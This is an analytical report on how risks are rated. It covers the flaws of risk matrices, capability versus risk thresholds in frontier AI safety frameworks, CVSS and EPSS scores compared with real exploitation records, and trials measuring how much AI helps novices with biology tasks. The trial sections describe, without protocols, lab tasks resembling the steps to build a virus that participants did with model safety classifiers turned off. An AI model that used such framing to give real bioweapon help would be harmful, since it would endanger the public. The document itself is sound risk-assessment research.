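Cox's mathematical analysis in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) found that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 per cent of randomly selected pairs of hazards. This is partly because a matrix can give very different risks the same rating, which he called range compression. It can also give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. Cox added that different users may rate the same risk in opposite ways, because they must interpret the categories themselves. He also argued that the categories cannot guide spending well. A cheap measure that halves a medium risk may do more good per dollar than an expensive one that barely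 reduces a high risk, but the ratings don't account for a measure's cost or effect.

Cox proposed three modest requirements for a sensible risk matrix, summarised in the Eight to Late blog post *Visualising content and context using issue maps* (2009). Every risk in the highest category should be larger than every risk in the lowest. A small change in probability or impact should not move a risk from the lowest category to the highest. Risks of equal size should have the same colour as far as possible. According to *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, these rules allow only one way to colour a three-by-three or four-by-four matrix with evenly divided axes and three colours, and two ways to colour a five-by-five matrix. Practitioners seldom follow these rules. JPT's *Risk management*, an article in a petroleum engineering magazine, reports that most of the papers it covered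 coloured their matrices inconsistently, with some red cells representing less risk than some yellow ones.

Cox's most serious result concerns hazards whose frequency falls as their severity rises. Consider a two-by-two matrix with both axes running from 0 to 1 and the line between Low and High at 0.5. The matrix rates a hazard low if it is Low on both axes and medium if it is High on one. Now suppose that for every hazard

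frequency = 0.75 − severity

The matrix rates a hazard with severity 0.6 and frequency 0.15 as medium, although its risk is only 0.09. It rates a hazard with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 as low, although its risk is 0.14. Every medium hazard on the line has a risk below 0.125, and every low hazard has a risk of at least 0.125. Whenever the matrix gives two of these hazards different ratings, the higher rating goes to the one with the lower risk. A coin toss would rank them correctly half the time, and Cox called matrices "worse than useless" in such cases.

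Vatanpour and colleagues expect this pattern to be common, because organisations work hardest to prevent the worst accidents and so make them rarer. AI developers that put their strictest safeguards on their most dangerous capabilities would create the same pattern.

The researchers used the transfusion data to test Cox's warning on real hazards. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), yet the matrix put the 12 hazards in the right broad order, with every medium risk larger than every low one. It did compress the range, since the low category contained risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold spread. To find a reversal, the researchers had to fit a curve to the data and generate four additional hazards. Two of these were rated medium, with estimated risks of 0.21 and 0.50, while a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 was rated low. This shows that reversals are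 possible with plausible numbers, but not that they are frequent. The real data were also a weak test because they contained no hazards in the upper categories.

Several replies to Cox have defended the matrix or tried to repair it. Vatanpour and colleagues describe a proposal by Levine to use logarithmic scales, which reduce range compression because each step covers a fixed multiple. They also describe a method for drinking water in Alberta that assigns numbers to frequency and consequence, multiplies them, and uses the result to place each hazard in the matrix. This probably avoids reversals, but the risk is calculated from the numbers and the matrix only displays the result. The consultant Julian Talbot (2018) argues that matrices prompt useful discussion, keep workshops on track and make priorities somewhat more consistent, and that the discussion is sometimes worth more than the rating.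 Vatanpour and colleagues similarly would keep the matrix as one input to a decision but would not base the decision on it alone. This is a reasonable defence of using a matrix in a workshop, where the people who chose the rating are present, but it is less relevant to someone who sees only the final label.

Expected loss in dollars would avoid all these errors of scale, but a single number can still leave out too much. A 0.1 per cent chance of losing $10 million and a 10 per cent chance of losing $100,000 both have an expected loss of $10,000. A small company might survive many losses of $100,000 and go bankrupt after one of $10 million. Regulators in other industries often keep probability and severity separate for this reason. They plot how often accidents occur against how many people they kill, and set a limit on the frequency of accidents of each size. Ziosi and colleagues note that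 established standards do not require a single value for risk.

### The case for putting severity first

The discussion so far has relied on known probabilities, but nobody knows the probabilities for a new kind of catastrophe. This is the main argument for rating by severity or capability alone. Raman and colleagues point out that capability metrics avoid the compounding uncertainty of likelihood estimates. If an estimate multiplies four probabilities, and each could be three times too high or too low, the product could be wrong by a factor of 81 in either direction.

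When probabilities are this uncertain, Brown and Cox recommend listing all the probabilities that fit the evidence and choosing the action that minimises the maximum expected loss. This can justify a severity ranking. Suppose the evidence gives no reason to think any harm is more probable than another, so that each has the same highest plausible probability, q. The worst-case expected loss of each harm is then q × L, where L is the loss if the harm occurs. Ranking the harms by worst-case expected loss therefore gives the same order as ranking them by severity, whatever the value of q.

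The justification holds only while evaluators are equally ignorant of each harm's probability. If evidence shows that harm A from the first example has at most a 0.2 per cent chance and harm B at most a 15 per cent chance, their worst-case expected losses are $20,000 and $75,000, and B ranks first again. Rough evidence about who can access a system, or how well its safeguards work, may be enough to rank two harms even without a precise probability for either.

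Another reason for caution is that a developer can end a delay but cannot take back published weights, so a mistaken release may do far more harm than a mistaken delay. Raman and colleagues recommend a margin of safety for this reason, and suggest that a threshold for open-weight models might be set halfway to the ability of a human expert. Irreversibility is a good reason to act at a lower probability of harm, but probability still matters. Across 50 independent releases with the same severity rating, the chance of at least one irreversible disaster is about 40 per cent if each release carries a 1 per cent chance, and about 0.5 per cent if each carries a 0.01 per cent chance.

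Intelligent adversaries make likelihood even harder to estimate, because they respond to what defenders do. Brown and Cox imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. If an attacker knows the ranking and avoids the top attacks because defenders will be ready for them, the ranking becomes wrong. If the attacker instead picks whichever attack the experts consider most likely to succeed, the ranking comes true only because the attacker followed it, and a random order would have been just as accurate. Similarly, an AI developer that relaxed its safeguards against a misuse it judged unlikely could make that misuse more likely.

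Their worked example shows how much this can matter. An attacker can choose plan A, with a 30 per cent chance of success, or plan B, with a 60 per cent chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can concentrate on one plan's target and cut the deaths there to 100,000, or split the budget and cut the deaths at either target to 200,000. A conventional analysis predicts plan B, so the defender puts all the defences there. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether plan B will work, there is a 60 per cent chance that they use B and a 40 per cent chance that they switch to A. Concentrating on B then saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the budget saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

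A severity-only rating would treat the two plans as equal, because each could kill a million people. It would therefore favour splitting the budget, which is the better choice in this version of the example. But if the attacker can learn little in advance, B remains the attacker's best plan. Concentrating the budget on B then saves 540,000 lives on average, compared with 480,000 from splitting it. The defender cannot determine from severity alone which situation applies. Brown and Cox's remedy is to model what the attacker might learn, which requires more information about likelihood.

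Multiplying averages can also mislead when the factors are related. In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) examined a formula that US agencies used to assess terrorism risk. Brown and Cox repeat the criticism that it ignores correlations between its terms. Suppose half of all targets have a 20 per cent chance of being attacked and a 20 per cent chance that an attack succeeds, and for the other half both figures are 80 per cent. Both averages are 50 per cent, so multiplying them gives 25 per cent, but the true average chance of a successful attack is 34 per cent. The same error could affect estimates for AI misuse if the most capable attackers are also the most likely to try.

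The last argument is about false precision. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and look more exact than they are, especially when people use them to compare different fields. Suppose a developer estimates a 0.15 per cent chance of misuse and its break-even point is 0.2 per cent, so the estimate favours release. If the evidence is equally consistent with anything from 0.01 to 2 per cent, the decision depends on which figure in that range the estimator happened to choose. A severity label at least avoids implying a precise likelihood. However, a developer that decides using only the label is still relying on an unwritten assumption about likelihood.

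### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

These arguments bear on the debate over whether developers should set capability thresholds or risk thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers added safeguards or restrictions. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of a rule that an AI system must not add more than a set number of percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage. Other industries already use risk thresholds. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour.

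Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds. A developer can state risk thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and so apply the same standard to both. Capability thresholds set separately for each field may allow far more risk in one than in another. Setting a risk threshold in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing the results, that whatever risk it found is acceptable. They criticise developers for asking mainly whether a capability could cause great harm and neglecting how likely it is to do so. This can make thresholds too strict if attackers lack access or defenders are well prepared, or too lax if many more people attempt an attack than the developer assumed.

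Their main objection to risk thresholds is that estimates of AI risk are unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence on malicious actors. A strict risk threshold also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. One way to limit this is to ask different assessors about different stages of an attack, so that no one person controls the overall estimate.

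Deciding how much risk to accept is hard even when the estimates are good. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of regulators' limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. The accepted likelihood ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, a factor of 100,000. The activities and their benefits also differ, so the regulators are not necessarily contradicting one another. But an operator could not determine whether it may go ahead just from knowing that an accident could kill 1,000 people.

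As a compromise, they recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. Risk estimates would inform these choices without determining them, and could play a larger role if they become more reliable.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that ten attempts a year get past a system's safeguards. If the developer will accept one successful attack every ten years, at most 1 per cent of those attempts may succeed. The developer can then look for the level of capability at which the success rate would pass 1 per cent, and set its threshold there. Evaluators would test only capability, but the threshold would include an estimate of likelihood.

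That estimate holds only while its assumptions do. If vetting cuts the number of people with harmful intent who can reach the system from 200 to two, the expected number of successful attacks stays within the limit even if every attempt that gets past the safeguards succeeds. If the developer publishes the weights, the safeguards may no longer stop any attempts and the number of potential attackers may grow, so the old threshold would be far too high. A capability rating can therefore be enough for one form of release but not another, even when the developer carefully derived its threshold from a risk estimate.

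Gekker and colleagues prefer capability thresholds because experts can agree on them more easily, and they cite Koessler and colleagues in support. They want people to argue about the threshold while designing the evaluation, because a dispute over the final result does more damage. This is sensible, but it moves the argument about likelihood to an earlier stage without resolving it. Koessler and colleagues' approach would also require an estimate, however rough, of whether the risk at the threshold is acceptable.

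Developers have mostly adopted capability thresholds without the risk thresholds meant to support them. Ziosi and colleagues found in 2026 that the thresholds in use still mainly capture whether a harm is possible, which makes it harder to justify any particular safeguard or decide how strong it should be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored one developer's framework 0 per cent on whether it expresses its risk tolerance as severity times probability. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues for replacing qualitative descriptions with measurable probabilities tied to specific harms. It proposes using Bayesian networks, diagrams that connect events and assign probabilities to the connections. These would make the assumptions about attackers and safeguards explicit, so a developer could update the threshold when an assumption changed.

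## Severity scores compared with records of real exploitation

How well a severity ranking tracks risk depends partly on how much likelihood varies from one harm to the next. Software flaws are the one field where researchers can check this on a large scale, because they can compare a flaw's severity score with records of whether attackers used it. According to Allodi's doctoral thesis on software risk, organisations that use CVSS scores to estimate risk assume that every flaw is equally likely to be exploited. In another paper, Allodi found that exploitation follows a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a small share of flaws attracts most of the attacks.

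### Coverage and efficiency

Defenders have to choose which flaws to fix first. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, cite research in which companies typically fixed only about 15.5 per cent of their open flaws in a month. They judge a rule for choosing flaws by two measures. Coverage is the share of all exploited flaws that the rule selects. Efficiency is the share of the selected flaws that attackers exploit. (Statisticians call these recall and precision.)

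Suppose attackers exploit 50 out of 1,000 flaws, and a rule selects 400 of the 1,000, including 35 of the exploited ones.

coverage = 35 ÷ 50 = 70 per cent

efficiency = 35 ÷ 400 = 8.75 per cent

A random choice of 400 flaws would include about 20 of the 50, giving 40 per cent coverage and 5 per cent efficiency. The rule is better than chance, but 365 of the 400 repairs go to flaws that nobody attacks. A stricter rule usually raises efficiency and lowers coverage. A team that fixed all 1,000 flaws would have 100 per cent coverage and 5 per cent efficiency.

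Both measures count flaws but don't measure the damage, so an attack that shuts down a hospital counts the same as one that defaces a web page. Studies that use them can therefore show whether severity scores track the likelihood of exploitation, but not whether they track expected loss.

### The case-control study

Allodi and Massacci (2014), in *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies*, studied software flaws with the method epidemiologists used in the 1950s to link smoking to lung cancer. Those epidemiologists compared patients with similar people who did not have the disease. Allodi and Massacci's 2013 preprint, *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, describes the data. The cases were 1,277 flaws that the security company Symantec had seen attackers exploit. The three comparison lists were the 49,599 flaws in the National Vulnerability Database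 (NVD), 8,122 with publicly available demonstration code, and 114 that criminals had built into attack kits for sale on the black market.

The raw counts show a weak link between CVSS score and exploitation. Fixing every flaw that scored 9 or more would have covered 48 per cent of the exploited flaws, with an efficiency (the share of fixed flaws that were exploited) of about 9 per cent. Lowering the cut-off to 6 would have raised coverage to 79 per cent and cut efficiency to less than 4 per cent. Flaws above the lower cut-off were about three times as likely to be exploited as flaws below it, so the score carried some information about likelihood. But more than half of the flaws that nobody exploited also scored above 6.

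A raw comparison can mislead, because Symantec may be less likely to detect attacks on old or rare software. The researchers therefore drew random samples from the three lists, matched them to the exploited flaws on technical characteristics, and checked how much the score still helped. They estimated that a defender who used CVSS alone to decide what to patch would reduce risk by only 3 per cent. Adding evidence of demonstration code or a black-market exploit raised the reduction to as much as 60 per cent.

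The black-market list was by far the best guide to which flaws were exploited. Symantec had recorded attacks on about 76 per cent of the flaws in the criminals' kits, compared with 4 per cent of the other flaws with demonstration code and 2 per cent of the remaining flaws in NVD. A flaw's presence in a kit is evidence that someone intends to attack it, and no CVSS Base metric measures that intent. But the kits contained so few flaws that a defender who fixed only those would have missed more than 90 per cent of the exploited ones.

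The study used the second version of CVSS, which FIRST has since replaced twice. Symantec's data also left out attacks by individual hackers on particular companies and recorded whether attackers had exploited a flaw, but not how often. The 3 per cent figure is therefore best read as evidence about mass attacks on ordinary users before 2013.

### CVSS cut-offs and EPSS

The developers of EPSS have run larger comparisons. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) covers 25,159 flaws published between June 2016 and June 2018. Attackers exploited 921 of them, or 3.7 per cent, within a year of publication. The researchers fitted a simple statistical model to the earlier flaws and tested it on 6,550 later ones, of which attackers exploited 276.

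| CVSS cut-off | Flaws selected | Coverage | Efficiency | Flaws selected by EPSS for the same coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 432 | 14.9% | 9.5% | 61 |
| 9 or more | 813 | 25.0% | 8.5% | 181 |
| 7 or more | 2,773 | 62.7% | 6.2% | 1,091 |
| 5 or more | 4,466 | 79.0% | 4.9% | 1,712 |
| 4 or more | 6,241 | 96.7% | 4.3% | 4,443 |

Choosing flaws at random would have had an efficiency of 4.2 per cent, so the lowest cut-off was hardly better than chance. Even among flaws with the maximum score of 10, attackers exploited fewer than one in ten. EPSS required less work at every level of coverage, but its advantage shrank as coverage rose. A team using EPSS would still have had to fix two-thirds of the list to catch nearly all the exploited flaws.

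The 2023 paper tested the third version of EPSS on all flaws published by 1 December 2022, comparing its scores with attacks observed over the following 30 days. It also tested simpler rules, including one based on CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which lists flaws that attackers are known to have used, and one based on Metasploit, a toolkit security testers use to simulate attacks.

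| Rule | Share of all flaws selected | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker needs no prior access | 70% | 88.1% | 5.1% |
| CVSS 9.1 or more | About 15% | 33.5% | 6.1% |
| EPSS version 3, same workload | About 15% | 90.4% | 24.1% |
| In Metasploit | About 1% | 14.9% | 60.5% |
| In the KEV catalogue | 0.5% | 5.9% | 53.2% |

A defender who fixed every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would have had to fix about 110,000 flaws to reach 82 per cent coverage. With an EPSS cut-off of 0.088, the defender would have reached the same coverage by fixing just under 14,000.

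These results probably overstate how well EPSS performs. Its developers ran the test, and the attack data came from the same companies that supplied the training data. The training data also covered a year of attacks, ending only a month before the test began, so it included flaws that attackers were using month after month. Recognising those flaws is useful to a defender, but it is easier than predicting which new flaws attackers will choose. *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026) summarises a later test that used the same EPSS cut-off of 0.088 and found much lower coverage. Researchers applied a filter based on EPSS, KEV and CVSS to 28,377 flaws and caught 48.89 per cent of the exploited ones. The additional CVSS filter may explain part of the difference.

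EPSS's probabilities were fairly accurate. Its developers measured them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and what happened, where 0 is perfect. EPSS scored 0.016. Because exploitation is rare, a forecaster who gave every flaw the average probability of about 4 per cent would have scored about 0.04, more than twice as high.

### Where likelihood scores fail

*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, an independent study by Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), rated 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. It used CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and the Exploitability Index, an academic tool that predicts exploitation from a flaw's description and the product's history. Only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four systems. When the scores were sorted into bands, agreement between any two systems was no better than chance.

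The choice of bands explains some of this disagreement. The researchers divided both the CVSS and EPSS scales into ten equal parts, but most EPSS probabilities are close to zero and most CVSS scores are not, so a flaw's two scores were unlikely to fall in the same band. Comparing the rank order of the flaws is fairer, and by that measure CVSS and EPSS had a weak to moderate correlation. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier analysis by Tan and colleagues of about 132,000 flaws with CVSS scores, which found no clear correlation.

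Thirteen of the 600 Microsoft flaws were in the KEV catalogue. CVSS gave 12 of them a score above 7. EPSS gave nine a probability below 0.1 and one a probability between 0.7 and 0.8, and had not yet scored the other three. CVSS gave high scores to more of the exploited flaws than EPSS did, but it also put more than half of all 600 flaws in its top three bands. A team that fixed every flaw scoring 7 or more would have covered 12 of the 13 exploited flaws, but its efficiency (the share of fixed flaws that were exploited) would have been below 4 per cent, compared with about 2 per cent for a random choice.

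Koscinski and colleagues then examined EPSS on a separate, larger sample, all 1,226 flaws in the KEV catalogue at the time. They looked up the EPSS score each flaw had at the start of every month before CISA listed it.

| Highest EPSS score before listing | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No score | 275 | 22.4% |
| Below 0.5 | 707 | 57.7% |
| 0.5 or more | 244 | 19.9% |

Only 102 flaws, or 8.3 per cent, ever reached an EPSS score of 0.9. Before exploitation became publicly known, a defender who checked EPSS each month would have found no score for more than a fifth of the exploited flaws. For most of the rest, the score would have indicated that exploitation was unlikely.

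Part of the gap comes from checking scores only once a month. EPSS publishes scores daily, so a flaw that became public on the 5th of a month and entered the catalogue on the 20th could have had a score that the monthly check missed. Attackers also exploit some flaws before anyone has reported them, when neither EPSS nor CVSS can score them.

The 0.5 threshold is also a demanding test of a probability forecast. If EPSS gives each of 100 flaws a 10 per cent chance of exploitation and attackers exploit ten of them, the forecasts were exactly right even though none reached 0.5. In the 2019 data, the median forecast was 5.7 per cent for flaws that attackers later exploited and 0.7 per cent for the others. The model separated the two groups fairly well, even though it gave the typical flaw in each group a low probability of exploitation. A low EPSS score is therefore a reason to fix other flaws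 first, but it is weak evidence that a particular flaw is safe to ignore.

### A test with a fixed workload

The fairest comparison would apply both scores to the same flaws on the same date, use each to select the same number of flaws, and then track which were exploited. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) came close to this. It reconstructed each score as it stood 30 days after a flaw's publication and excluded flaws already in CISA's KEV catalogue by that date. It then selected the top 5 per cent of the remaining flaws by each score and counted how many of them CISA added to the catalogue in the next 180 days.

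| | Published March to December 2025 | Published January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible flaws | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Later listed in KEV | 40 | 11 |
| Flaws each score could select | 1,919 | 758 |
| Caught by CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| Caught by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Missed by both | 21 | 6 |

Choosing 5 per cent of flaws at random would have caught about two of the 40 flaws in the 2025 group. CVSS caught more than twice as many, and EPSS caught eight times as many. Efficiency was tiny for both, at 0.26 per cent for CVSS and 0.83 per cent for EPSS, because so few flaws were listed later. EPSS's coverage of 40 per cent is far below the 90 per cent in its developers' own test. The two tests define exploitation differently, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a drop would be expected when flaws with known attacks are left out.

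The CVSS result depended heavily on chance. In the 2025 group, 3,743 flaws tied at 9.8 for the last 1,678 places on the list, and Martinuz and Ceravolo chose the ones published first. The best possible choice among the tied flaws would have raised the number of exploited flaws on the CVSS list from five to nine, still well short of 16. In the 2026 group, the CVSS list could have included anywhere from one to five exploited flaws, so its lead of four to three means very little. Eleven exploited flaws are in any case too few to settle which score is better.

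CVSS scores also depend on who assigned them. One flaw published in December 2025 had a score of 9.9 from an outside organisation a week after publication, which put it on the study's CVSS list. By day 30, NVD had published its own rating of 8.8, which replaced the earlier score under the study's rules and removed the flaw from the list. Over the same three weeks, the flaw's EPSS probability rose from 0.035 to 0.638. CISA added it to the KEV catalogue in March 2026. Most of the CVSS scores in the study came from organisations other than NVD. Without those scores, the CVSS list included one of the 40 flaws in the 2025 group and none of the 11 in the 2026 group.

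The study's counts also show how little time defenders have. Of the flaws published in the 2025 period, 70 were in the KEV catalogue within a week of publication, another 22 within 30 days, and only 40 in the following six months. More than half of the known exploited flaws were therefore in the catalogue before either score had been public for more than a few days.

### A network that few criminals want to attack

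Hellsten and colleagues compared how scoring systems rated 659 records of software flaws in a model of the Ukrainian power grid network that attackers disrupted in December 2015, cutting electricity to as many as 225,000 customers. EPSS correlated strongly with IronMiner, a commercial threat score from Lockheed Martin, the employer of several of the researchers. Both correlated only moderately with CVSS. SSVC assigned its lowest level of urgency to 621 of the 659 records. The researchers did not test any of the scores against later attacks, so we cannot tell from the disagreement alone which score was right.

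Their case does expose a weakness in EPSS. They note that the probabilities for substation equipment are very low because criminals would find it hard to make money from attacking it. Those probabilities may be accurate for criminals in general but a poor guide for a grid operator whose adversary is a hostile state. A severity score could be a better warning for that operator because it ignores how many attackers are interested.

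The length of the forecast matters too. For 113 of the flaws, the median EPSS probability was 3 per cent over 30 days. The researchers converted the scores to a full year by assuming that the probability stayed constant:

yearly probability = 1 − (1 − monthly probability)^(365 ÷ 30)

The median rose to 35 per cent. A hospital that can install an update next week and a power station that can shut down for maintenance only once a year could reasonably draw opposite conclusions from the same EPSS score.

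In 2019, Jacobs and colleagues warned against multiplying CVSS scores by EPSS probabilities, because CVSS scores are only a ranking. They recommended looking at the two side by side, putting flaws that are high on both first and flaws that are low on both last. For the rest, someone has to consider what the affected system does and how well it is protected. Hellsten and colleagues later suggested, as an untested rule of thumb, multiplying the CVSS score by a number for the SSVC decision and by one plus the EPSS probability. This gives likelihood very little influence. A flaw with a 0.1 per cent chance of exploitation has its score multiplied by 1.001, and one with a 90 per cent chance by 1.9, so a 900-fold difference in likelihood less than doubles the result.

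### What the records miss

No record of exploitation is complete, and the gaps affect severity and likelihood scores differently. Most of the sensors that supply data to EPSS sit at the edge of internet-facing networks, so Jacobs and colleagues expect them to miss many attacks on medical devices, cars and industrial equipment. The sensors also cannot distinguish researchers' attempts from criminals'. EPSS has an advantage over severity scores in any test that uses sensor data, because its developers trained it to predict what sensors detect.

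CISA adds a flaw to the KEV catalogue only when it has evidence of exploitation, and may do so well after the first attack. A flaw that appears to have been exploited after its score rose may already have been under attack for months. The catalogue is also small. In December 2022, it contained about 6 per cent of the almost 8,000 flaws on which the sensors detected exploitation attempts. The sensors detected no attempts that month on nearly half of the flaws in the catalogue. Two reasonable definitions of "exploited" thus produce largely different lists, and a score's apparent accuracy depends on which definition a study uses.

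Defenders also change the outcome that the studies measure. Suppose attackers would exploit 20 out of 100 flaws with a score of 9.8 if nobody fixed them. The high score prompts most organisations to install the updates within days, so attackers exploit only five. The measured efficiency of the rule then falls from 20 to 5 per cent because people followed it. This effect could make CVSS look worse than it is, but none of these studies can measure by how much, since nobody knows what attackers would have done otherwise. It is unlikely to explain the whole result, because many organisations take months to install updates. In the 2019 paper's data on almost 300 companies, the median time to fix a flaw was 100 days.

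Better software design has a similar effect. Dumitraș (2014) reports that the share of flaws that attackers exploited fell notably after the release of Internet Explorer 7 and Adobe Reader 10. Both products had gained a sandbox, a barrier that contains malicious code if an attack gets in. The link between a flaw's severity and its chance of exploitation can therefore change between versions of a product, and a rate measured on old software may not hold for new software. Changes in attackers' habits can also alter this link. Jacobs and colleagues raised the possibility in 2019 that attackers might read published EPSS scores and switch to flaws with low ones, though they considered this speculative.

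The largest gap in the evidence is data on damage. Koscinski and colleagues call for records of what exploitation did to the organisations affected. Without those records, nobody can check whether either score, or the two together, follows expected loss. The existing evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that CVSS scores carry some information about likelihood. Attackers exploit high-scoring flaws more often than low-scoring ones, but the great majority of flaws with even the highest scores have no recorded attack.

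### Flaws found by AI systems

A flaw that an AI system has just discovered has no history of exploitation, and it has no EPSS score until someone publishes it. Its developers gave up the ability to score unpublished flaws when they moved EPSS to a central model that runs on public data. Before publication, the people deciding which flaws to fix first have a severity rating and whatever the discoverer can demonstrate.

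A count of severe flaws is hard to translate into a number of attacks. If an AI system found 1,000 flaws with scores of 9 or more, and attackers exploited them at the rate seen in the 2019 test, about 85 would be exploited within a year of publication. The number could be much lower if developers fix the flaws before announcing them, or higher if attackers have similar AI tools and find the same flaws first. Many new flaws scoring 9.8 would also add to the ties that Martinuz and Ceravolo found. They point out that checking and testing still take resources even when software does the analysis and writes the fix, so someone must still decide which of the tied flaws to handle first.

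A working exploit is stronger evidence of risk than a severity label. In the 2019 data, attackers exploited 3.7 per cent of all flaws, 16.5 per cent of those with published demonstration code, and 37.1 per cent of those with a ready-to-use attack in a testing toolkit. The two higher rates are for code that attackers could obtain. If an AI system writes an exploit and the system's developer keeps it private, the exploit shows that an attack is feasible, and perhaps easy, but it does not help attackers as published code does, so those rates do not apply to it.

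## Controlled tests of what a capability rating leaves out

Attack records cover thousands of software flaws, but the attackers, defenders and products differ from one flaw to the next. An experiment can keep the AI model the same and change one other thing, such as who uses it or whether its filters are on. If the outcome changes a lot, a rating of the model's capability is not enough to predict that outcome. Several studies published in 2025 and 2026 come close to this design. Most concern biology and chemistry, and most used models that developers have since replaced.

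### Beginners in a biology laboratory

By early 2025, AI models were beating biologists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It was unclear whether a beginner could turn such answers into working experiments.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with a randomised controlled trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The models' safety classifiers, which normally filter answers about dangerous biology, were off.

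For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Staff told participants the goal of each task but gave no instructions, and participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

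The researchers declared in advance that the main outcome would be completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, chance had a large influence. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised its rate to 7.8 per cent, higher than the rate in the group without AI.

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. It met the standard among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, but this was one of several comparisons, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

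Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues later fitted a statistical model that pooled the results of all five tasks. It estimated that AI makes a beginner 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helps at all. For completing all three core tasks, the estimated ratio was 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary from the non-profit that ran the trial, calls the results a positive trend that is not statistically significant.

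### Why neither "no risk" nor "high risk" follows

The trial was too small to support a rating of "no risk". Hong and colleagues had planned it on the assumption that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would finish the core tasks, but far fewer did. At the internet group's success rate, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of finding a significant difference if AI truly doubled the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance if AI tripled them.

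The results don't show that the risk is high either. Multiplying the internet group's 6.6 per cent by the estimate of 1.32 gives 8.7 per cent, and the ends of the interval give 4.6 and 15.5 per cent. The low end would mean that AI made people slightly worse at the work. The tasks also left out much of what an attacker would have to do. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA work, and had participants complete the steps separately rather than as one project.

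The result is still useful for some decisions. Suppose a developer would restrict a model only if it at least tripled a beginner's chance of success at a typical laboratory task. The pooled estimate makes an effect that large unlikely for the mid-2025 models, so the developer would have a reason not to restrict them on those grounds. Another developer, facing the same severity of biological attack, might act on a 20 per cent increase. It could not yet tell whether the models meet that threshold, because 1.2 is well inside the interval.

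METR's post, written by a co-author of the trial, reports that the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. In a companion survey, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. They misjudged how well beginners would do on their own as well as how well they would do with AI. Without an internet-only group, a low success rate with AI could have suggested that the models were weak, when the tasks were in fact very hard.

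The trial measures part of the "success" link in the chain from capability to harm. It provides no information about how many people would attempt harm, because the participants were paid volunteers with no wish to hurt anyone. An increase in the success rate from 6.6 to 8.7 per cent means about 0.2 additional successes if ten people try and about 21 if a thousand do.

### Written tests and newer models

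In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners models of roughly the same generation but had them work only on a computer. Ten people without a science background answered biology questions, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Another 47 people with science and programming experience each typically did one coding or design task, with or without AI.

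AI raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent. The reported figure of 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, is a ratio of odds. The ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.4. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult troubleshooting questions, beginners scored 27.7 per cent with AI and 5.1 per cent without it. Experts who could use the internet but not AI scored 22.2 per cent.

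So models of the same generation roughly tripled accuracy on written tests but made no detectable difference to whether participants completed the core laboratory tasks. The two studies had different participants and tasks, so the gap between their results is only a rough guide to how much harder laboratory work is. Still, a capability rating based on the written tests would have suggested far more practical help than Hong and colleagues observed.

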